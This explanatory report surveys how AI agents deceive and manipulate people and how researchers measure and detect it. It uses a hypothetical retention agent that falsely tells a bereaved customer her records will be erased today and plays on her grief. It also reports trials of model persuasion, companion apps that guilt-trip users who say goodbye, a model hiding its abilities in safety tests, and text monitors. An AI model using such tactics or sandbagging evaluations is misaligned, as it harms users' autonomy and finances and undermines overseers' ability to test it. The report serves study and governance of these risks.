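# Governing AI agents that can deceive or manipulate people

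## What counts as deception or manipulation by an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools or conversation, with little human direction. Businesses use agents to serve customers, sell subscriptions and handle complaints, and much of that work consists of changing what people believe or do. An agent can do this fairly, by giving people information they need, or unfairly, by telling them false things or pressuring them when they cannot think clearly. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have started writing rules against the unfair methods. These rules need definitions of deception and manipulation that fit a machine. The older definitions, which philosophers and courts developed for people, often depend on what the speaker intended, and people disagree about whether an AI system intends anything.

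### Agents and the skills that let them persuade

Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce fluent language. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares the model alone to a copilot that produces content on request, and the agent to an autopilot that acts towards a goal. Agents fit this comparison to different degrees, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes in terms of autonomy (how much the agent does without further prompting), goal complexity (whether it can break a broad objective into parts and adapt its plan over time) and action space (what it can do in the world, which depends on its tools). For example, an agent without access to a billing system cannot cancel a subscription, whatever it tells the customer.

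People tend to state an agent's goal loosely. Kolt's example is a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which methods are off limits, so the agent has to decide. Usually one organisation, the developer, trains the model, and another, the deployer, puts the agent to work, as a shop does when it uses one to answer customers. EU law calls whoever puts a model or system on the market a "provider".

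To deceive someone, an agent needs some human-like skills. It has to keep track of what the other person knows, what she wants and where she is mistaken. It also has to plan a conversation, so that a remark in the third message prepares for a request in the tenth. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), likewise treats perception, planning and the ability to carry out a plan as preconditions of deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), explains that live conversation changes the risk because the system can adjust its tactics to each reply, it can move a person by steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the exchanges.

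An AI agent's remaining skill is presenting itself as a person. Klenk (2025) argues that generative AI lets people experience technology as if it were human, which leads to "as-if" social relationships with machines. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses people who come to believe that such a system is their friend or therapist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tens of millions of people now use companion apps, and a small minority of them appear to grow lonelier and spend less time with other people.

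### The cancellation example

An invented case shows how an agent can combine these skills when nobody has planned a fraud or told it to lie. A subscription service tells its agent to keep cancellations under 5%. Dana, who is recently bereaved, asks to end her $15-a-month plan. The agent replies that the service will erase her records today, although the service actually keeps them for 90 days. The agent also says that it will miss their talks. Dana stays for another year and pays $180.

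Anyone with the retention policy can verify that the claim about the records is false. The line about missing their talks is an emotional appeal, and it is much harder to say what would make it true or false.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, complains that writers disagree so much about what "deception" and "manipulation" mean that they risk arguing past each other. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, offer usable definitions. Persuasion is the broad category and covers any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting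 a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a type of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

Coercion and nudging are related to manipulation but distinct from it in this scheme. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, as the service would if it refused to release Dana until she paid a fee. Nudging changes how the options are laid out, such as by making "keep my plan" the larger button. The border between nudging and manipulation is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation. Both figures are true, and philosophers have not settled whether this is manipulation.

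Under these definitions, the claim about Dana's records may count as deception. The line about missing their talks may be manipulation without deception, since El-Sayed and colleagues point out that playing on someone's emotions need not give her a false belief. They also warn that fair and unfair methods mix in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. An agent could likewise tell Dana honestly what she would lose by leaving and then add the false deadline, so it makes more sense to judge each tactic than the whole conversation.

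It is hard to define how manipulation affects reasoning. If "bypassing reason" means escaping it altogether, then hardly anything qualifies beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising. If it means any non-rational influence, then a graphic warning about texting while driving qualifies too. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which fits the erasure claim, or as pressure short of coercion, which fits guilt trips and perhaps the agent's show of sadness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed account that covers both. It also describes a more practical view, held by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that lawmakers can manage with an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. This seems right for governance, provided that the definition clearly identifies those forms.

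Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms of manipulation. Process harm is the attack on a person's reasoning, and on their account every act of manipulation involves it, successful or not. Outcome harm occurs when the manipulation works and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. If Dana had ignored the deadline and cancelled, she would have suffered only process harm. Outcome harm can also arise without manipulation. For example, good arguments may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when he has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

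Dana's outcome harm is uncertain. She lost the full $180 she paid only if she would otherwise have left and the extra year was worth nothing to her. Even if the service turned out to be a comfort to her, few philosophers would conclude that the agent did nothing wrong, because hardly anyone holds that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distinction between manipulation and the harm it causes also affects what a developer can measure. Before release, a developer can observe a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) more easily than their efficacy (how far they change what people believe or do).

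### The problem of intent

The word "deliberately" is important in the definition of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi inadvertently misled Paul but did not deceive him, though some allow that deception can also be inadvertent.

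Even those who require intent disagree about what the deceiver must believe. In one example, Michael has no view about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is actually dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception. The example matters for language models because an agent that tells Dana about erasure may have no settled representation of the retention policy.

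*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the earlier search for language in apes, uses a stricter definition: a system deceives only if it misleads another while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers who cannot show both should be careful with words that attribute mental states. This rule is sensible for scientists interpreting an experiment, but if regulators used it, Dana's case would stay open until somebody had established whether the claim was a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model internally represents as false.

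A definition of deception can keep intent if intent is defined by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. The agent meets this test if another policy would have been just as preferable to it had the outcome been guaranteed in advance. Suppose Dana were going to believe that her records would vanish today whatever the agent wrote. If the agent would then have done just as well without the sentence, the purpose of the sentence was to produce that belief. The definition excludes accidents without requiring a theory of machine consciousness. However, it assumes that the agent ranks its options consistently, which is a fairly strong assumption about a system that may answer the same message differently from one run to the next.

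Chen and colleagues try to define deception without referring to intent. In their definition, deception occurs when a sender's signal leads the receiver to form a belief and act reasonably on it, the action benefits or could benefit the sender, and the belief is inconsistent with the sender's own. They separate deception from hallucination, the confident production of made-up content, by looking for a pattern. A false statement begins to look strategic if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, recurs in similar situations, and changes what receivers do in experiments. One transcript of Dana's chat would not be enough to establish any of this, but the service's logs might be, if the false deadline appeared mainly when customers tried to leave.

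This proposal has two difficulties. First, it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so it depends on the sender having beliefs, which the functional definition was meant to make unnecessary. Second, it is not obvious what counts as a benefit to an agent. Dana's money goes to the service, so the agent gains only in the sense that its instructions or training favour keeping her as a customer.

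The case for loosening the requirement of intent also draws on how people manipulate each other. Philosophers have argued that people can manipulate through a mixture of aim and recklessness, wanting someone to do a thing and not caring how they bring it about. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, stresses that responsible development depends on an appropriate concept of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk's own account treats manipulation as influence that disregards whether it shows people real reasons. The same entry raises the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it. That would fit the subscription service rather well. It wanted fewer cancellations, and the question would be what it did to stop the agent from getting them unfairly.

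### Judging a statement by its effect

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception and manipulation by their effect on the listener rather than by the speaker's state of mind. A statement is deceptive on some question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been presented with all the available relevant information and has had adequate time to think. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. The conditions are only semi-ideal because they don't require her to reason well or draw the right conclusion, which keeps the test close to something researchers could try on real people.

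For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability that the listener gives to a claim before hearing a statement, *p′* the probability she gives it afterward, and *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement misleads her if |*p′* − *q*| is greater than |*p* − *q*|. Suppose Dana thinks it 20% likely that her records will be deleted today, and would put it at 2% after reading the retention policy. If the agent's message raises her estimate to 90%, the gap grows from 18 percentage points to 88. By this definition, overselling a true claim can also mislead. If a listener moves from 50% to 95% when full information would have moved her to 70%, the gap grows from 20 points to 25.

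Tarsney judges deception by the listener's own standard to avoid paternalism. If the standard were what people ought to believe, an AI system could hide evidence of vaccine side effects to lead people to the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as deception. Tarsney would count it as deception if the listener would reject that belief when fully informed.

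Tarsney also argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. Human societies tolerate much mild deception. For example, a carmaker may advertise a safety award and omit that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People cope because they expect such omissions and are roughly equal in intelligence. But a model can write personally to millions of people, and a more capable one may learn to mislead them without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust it blindly, as Tarsney trusts a navigation app. The argument is persuasive for agents that adapt to each customer at scale, but weaker for an agent that reads out a fixed retention script, since a large call centre can do the same with human staff.

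True but misleading statements are harder to classify. Suppose the agent had told Dana only that cancelling leads to permanent deletion of her records. This is true, because the records are deleted after 90 days, but she may well think it would happen today. Philosophers call such a statement a palter if the speaker makes it in order to mislead. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but she has tried to deceive John. Under the traditional definition, then, the agent's statement deceives Dana only if the agent meant her to draw the wrong conclusion. Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", but that standard would not cover the statement, because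 it is true. Under Tarsney's test, the statement is deceptive if it tends to make Dana more confident of immediate loss than she would be with the policy in front of her.

Despite that advantage, the test has problems. Its verdict depends on which question one picks, since the deletion sentence may improve Dana's beliefs about whether her records will ever disappear while worsening her beliefs about when. Tarsney also defines "available" information as information available to humanity as a whole, such as records on the public internet. If the 90-day rule appears only in an internal manual, a semi-ideal Dana never sees it, and even the outright falsehood might pass. A regulator could fix this by counting whatever the deployer knows as available. The test also treats honest mistakes and deliberate deception alike. This makes sense for protecting listeners, but it is a poor guide to blame or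 to remedies, since Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration for hallucination, and adversarial testing for deception.

Tarsney disagrees more deeply with Akbulut and colleagues about process. If the agent plays on Dana's grief and she would, on reflection, endorse staying, that choice involves no manipulation under Tarsney's definition, but it still involves process harm under theirs. Tarsney defends the focus on results by noting that people often bypass deliberation harmlessly, as when they follow trustworthy advice. This defense works for advice but seems much less convincing for a guilt trip that happens to end well. A rule that protects bereaved customers probably needs to cover the tactic as well as the result.

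The test is also laborious to apply. Evaluators would have to compare people's beliefs and choices before talking to the system, those they hold afterwards, and those they endorse when given full information and time. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of working hours for a single model, and concedes that it is not remotely realistic at scale because companies can so easily produce customised versions. The definition is therefore better used as a standard for checking quicker measures than as a test for every conversation.

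### Whose aim, and whose false belief

Cases that meet the same definition can call for different responses, so it helps to sort them by whose aim the deception serves and who is deceived.

| Aim served | Typical case | Who holds the false belief | Human intention behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user's | A fraudster has an agent write phishing messages | A third party | The fraudster means to deceive |
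| The deployer's | The cancellation example | The user | The service wants fewer cancellations; nobody asked for a lie |
| A goal the model acquired in training | A model hides its abilities in a safety test | The developer or a regulator | None need exist |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places manipulation under malicious use, the category where it is easiest to identify a person at fault. But the table shows only typical pairings. A political campaign may send voters messages written by an AI system without anyone on its staff knowing that some are false. Those messages serve the deployer's aim and deceive third parties. An AI system can also mislead ordinary users because of goals it acquired in training. Chen and colleagues describe models that agree with users' mistaken views to win their approval. They trace deceptive tendencies to imitation of human text, rewards that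 measure the wrong thing, and goals that carry over badly into new situations.

The cancellation example fits partly in two rows. The service supplied the target, but the tendency to invent a deadline may have come from training. An investigator could run Dana's conversation many times with the 5% target and many times without it, then compare how often the false claim appears. If the claim disappears without the target, the deployer's instruction helped produce it, but if it persists, the developer has a problem that would also affect the model's next customer.

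## Measuring how far AI systems can influence people

Rerunning Dana's conversation can show how likely the agent is to invent a deadline, but not how well the deadline works, because no customer is reading the replies. To learn how many people stay because of the deadline, researchers have to have real people talk to the system and compare them with similar people who did not. Several large experiments of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026. Some found that a chat of about ten minutes changes opinions a lot, while another found that eight weeks of covert argument barely changed them.

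### How a trial of manipulation works

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health. Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they stated a preference between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

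The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. Under explicit steering, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as moving the participant towards the riskier fund, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and they instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants in both of these groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group had no AI and instead turned over cards that mostly favoured one side. The study therefore compared a one-sided chat with one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than comparing the chat with nothing.

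Afterwards, participants gave their rating again and received two requests. One asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or speaking to a financial or health adviser. The other asked them to donate part of a bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on the investment strategy they had chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and researchers debriefed the participants at the end.

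Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. A belief "flipped" if the person started on the opposite side from the model or the cards and their second rating crossed the midpoint of 50. A belief was "strengthened" if the person started neutral or on the same side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The researchers then calculated odds ratios. In the finance studies, 327 people (65%) flipped after a chat with explicit steering and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 1.87. After the cards, 153 people (35%) flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.543. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

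### Effects by subject and country

The table gives odds ratios for each outcome, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it. A ratio of 1 means the chat did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
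| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, the chats had a clearly larger effect than the cards on both participants' beliefs and what they did with their money. After explicit steering, 62% of participants staked some of their extra bonus, compared with 52% after the cards. On public policy, the chats changed more beliefs and gathered more petition signatures, but the rise in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. Results were weaker in health, where explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, non-explicit steering strengthened fewer, and neither had a detectable effect on what participants did.

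This ranking depends partly on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the participants who could show that outcome. The finance cards, which looked like analysts' opinions, did so for only 17%. After a chat with the explicitly steered model, the shares were 59% for health and 49% for finance. On that outcome, the model's odds ratio in health was low more because the cards worked well than because the chat worked poorly. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

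Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas British and American participants differed in five of the 12 comparisons listed in the appendix. On policy and health, Indian participants agreed more often to requests for commitments and money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. American participants donated more often than British ones in the policy studies. These comparisons pool the chats and the cards, so they show that populations respond differently to the whole exercise but do not isolate how susceptible each one is to AI. Even so, a regulator in India could not safely rely on a trial conducted only in the UK.

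### Manipulative tactics and their effects

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model read every reply in the policy chats and look for eight tactics. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The deadline that Dana's agent invented would count as false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had a goal to pursue but was instructed not to deceive.

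Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the two groups who talked to the AI did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Some tactics may have backfired. Participants whose chats contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change. These correlations do not establish cause, since a model may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for multiple comparisons.

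The finding that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy rests only on policy chats, because the researchers had not checked their automated judge on other topics. In finance and health, explicit steering changed some beliefs more often than non-explicit steering. The outcome measure also counts everyone who changed their mind, including people who responded to a good argument. The finding does not show that manipulative tactics never work.

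The finding is still awkward for a regulator who can only inspect a model's behaviour. If a developer cut the rate of manipulative replies by two thirds, an inspector reading transcripts would record a great improvement, though the model might be changing almost as many minds as before. The inspector could also penalise a model whose clumsy guilt trips drive people away. Counting tactics remains useful for enforcing a rule against the tactics themselves, but a rule that depends on harm to the person needs evidence of how people were affected. That evidence could come from a trial or from the deployer's own records, which might show whether customers who saw the false deadline cancelled less often than those who did not.

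Counting tactics is not straightforward either. On clear examples, the automated judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with lay raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the judge more often than with the lay raters, but agreement was low in both comparisons. A legal limit on the rate of manipulative replies would therefore have to specify who counts them and how. Regulators can repeat the method using materials from Google DeepMind. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company was releasing everything needed to run these trials. Google DeepMind now also has an exploratory risk threshold for manipulation.

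### What makes a model persuasive

If manipulative tactics add little, most of the persuasion must come from something else, and the best candidate is the amount of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models. Each model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies that the researchers assigned at random. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and moral appeals worked less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

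A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. This suggests that a developer who tests a model for persuasion only at launch could miss a large change in a routine update.

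Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had the chat model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Rules that apply only to the biggest developers would not cover someone who did this at home.

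The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

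The errors do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to fabricate information increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. They look like a by-product of producing so many claims, but they still mislead anyone who believes them. The count of manipulative tactics can also miss them, because a made-up statistic need not involve fear, guilt, false urgency or any of the other five tactics. A model could therefore persuade people with a stream of false figures and be recorded as using no manipulative tactics.

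### AI systems against expert persuaders

The same mechanism helps explain why AI systems now beat skilled people at written persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the position again. They did not know whether they were chatting with an AI system or a person, although earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

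The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary members of the public. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap only to 4.1 points.

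The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell false claims from accurate ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to their sense that the other side had lied.

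This result gives some support to limiting the length or speed of replies, though that would be an unusual form of regulation. Such a limit would make the systems less useful for everything else, and a short false claim could still do a lot of damage, as Dana's agent did with one sentence about her records.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

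### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it as they would any other assistant. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to spend eight weeks arguing against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

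The covert campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). The single open chat shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would swing the result by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open chat would swing it by 21 points.

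These results are consistent with the earlier experiments because they measure different quantities. The earlier experiments, like the open chat, estimate how far a persuasive conversation shifts people's views, while the covert campaign also takes into account how often such a conversation happens. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to prompt it. Politics is also rare in everyday chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

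Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of these people had changed their views as much as those in the open chat, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the covert messages must also have been weak. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income at most once in a session, in a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. That is too short for the large number of claims that made AI persuasive in the other experiments.

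A company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder, which would make it easier to catch. Even this restrained campaign led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them a little less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the same prompts over time and checking whether the replies change. For this task, a regulator needs to observe only the model's behaviour.

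The result is reassuring about elections, but much less so about commerce. A political chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a customer who wants to cancel raises the subject herself. Dana's agent had only one decision to influence and had her full attention while she made it, so its position was closer to the open chat than to the covert campaign.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

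Companion apps have a similar opportunity whenever a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first examined three sets of real chatbot conversations and found that between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, they found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of replies. The rates were 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation.

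The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the farewell, and role-playing physical restraint. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as Dana's agent did when it said it would miss their talks. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges with a new user. Flourish used none of them, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. It is unclear from the audit whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

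To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The others received one of five manipulative replies, all of which kept people longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average. Curiosity explained much of this effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five replies, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

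The comparison probably overstates the effect of manipulation itself. The polite farewell ended the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer, and a harmless question might also have kept people chatting for a while. Keeping people in a chat for an extra minute also doesn't show that the tactics would keep them subscribed for an extra year. The tactics may even hurt the apps, because in a later experiment they made people more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it. The needy and coercive messages had the largest effect.

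### Automated benchmarks

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have also built benchmarks, standard sets of prompts or scenarios that a program can run on any model. MACHIAVELLI (2023), an early benchmark, tests for deception, manipulation and power-seeking, and includes about 2.9 million labels generated by language models. OpenDeception simulates conversations between several AI agents. DeceptionBench (2025) covers 150 scenarios in areas such as healthcare, education and the economy.

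*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Its 660 prompts are intended to draw out six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own brand, cultivating a false friendship to retain users, agreeing with users dishonestly, claiming to be human or to have feelings, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it. Three language models judged the replies. Across the 14 models tested, 48% of conversations contained the pattern the prompt was meant to draw out, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are out of date. The average is also hard to interpret as a measure of manipulation, since a model can write harmful content on request without manipulating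 the person who asked for it.

*DarkBench* would not have caught Dana's agent. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the private instructions that companies add to their products, and a retention target of 5% is one of those instructions. They also note that their categories leave out "confirmshaming", or making people feel bad about declining an offer. They expect to find it in models that sell subscriptions.

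Other benchmarks do give the model a goal. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* that most studies produce deception by setting a hidden objective, which may not reflect how people really use these systems, so they look for deception in response to harmless prompts. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how a model behaves by default. But deployers do set objectives, so a test with a realistic sales or retention target would be more informative about a case like Dana's than either a harmless prompt or an instruction to deceive.

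Short tests may also miss behaviour that appears late. *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of simulated long tasks, found more deception in models that took longer to finish. Those models also needed more attempts, so the cause may have been difficulty or pressure rather than length alone. Tests with simulated users may also misstate how often a model manipulates real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the rate of manipulative replies roughly doubled, to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attributed this to differences in how real and simulated people behave in a conversation. Above all, simulated users have no beliefs to change and no money to lose, so a benchmark that relies on them can estimate propensity but cannot directly measure efficacy.

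### The limits of human trials

Experimenters may not cause serious harm, so they cannot test the cases regulators worry about most. Participants in these trials could lose at most a small bonus. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably treat such small losses as a warning sign of larger ones, but nobody knows how well the results apply when more is at stake. A person who stakes $1 on a chatbot's advice may be far more careful with her savings, or less careful if she is frightened or grieving. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and adds that Google DeepMind is still working out how to study higher-stakes conversations ethically.

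The participants were paid volunteers, mostly from online platforms. Velez and colleagues told theirs that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. Payment can increase the measured effect, because it keeps people in conversations they would otherwise leave. None of the trials specifically recruited people in crisis or the recently bereaved, and an average over thousands of adults could hide a large effect on a few of them. The trials also relied on text, although some people now talk to these systems aloud.

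Influence over long periods is the hardest to study. Most of the conversations lasted minutes, and even the eight-week experiment used a general assistant that inserted occasional remarks about economic policy. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of a growing effect, but this is weak evidence about a companion that someone confides in every night. Familiarity might make people more trusting or teach them to ignore guilt trips. De Freitas and colleagues doubted that guilt would keep people talking after a single short chat, since guilt usually depends on an established bond, and their results confirmed this. Their experiment could not test how guilt affects a customer like Dana, who was ending a relationship that had become part of her life.

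## Detecting when a model is lying

Human trials can show that a false deadline keeps customers subscribed, but not whether the agent that wrote it represented it as false. To investigate that, researchers have built lie detectors for three kinds of evidence. The easiest to get is what the agent says and does. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is harder to get. The activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, are the hardest.

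### Words and actions

A text monitor is a second model that reads a transcript of what an agent writes and does, including its requests to other software and the replies, and scores how suspicious it is, for example from 0 to 100. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, the transcript goes to a human reviewer or triggers an automatic block. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to have one advanced agent monitor another in this way.

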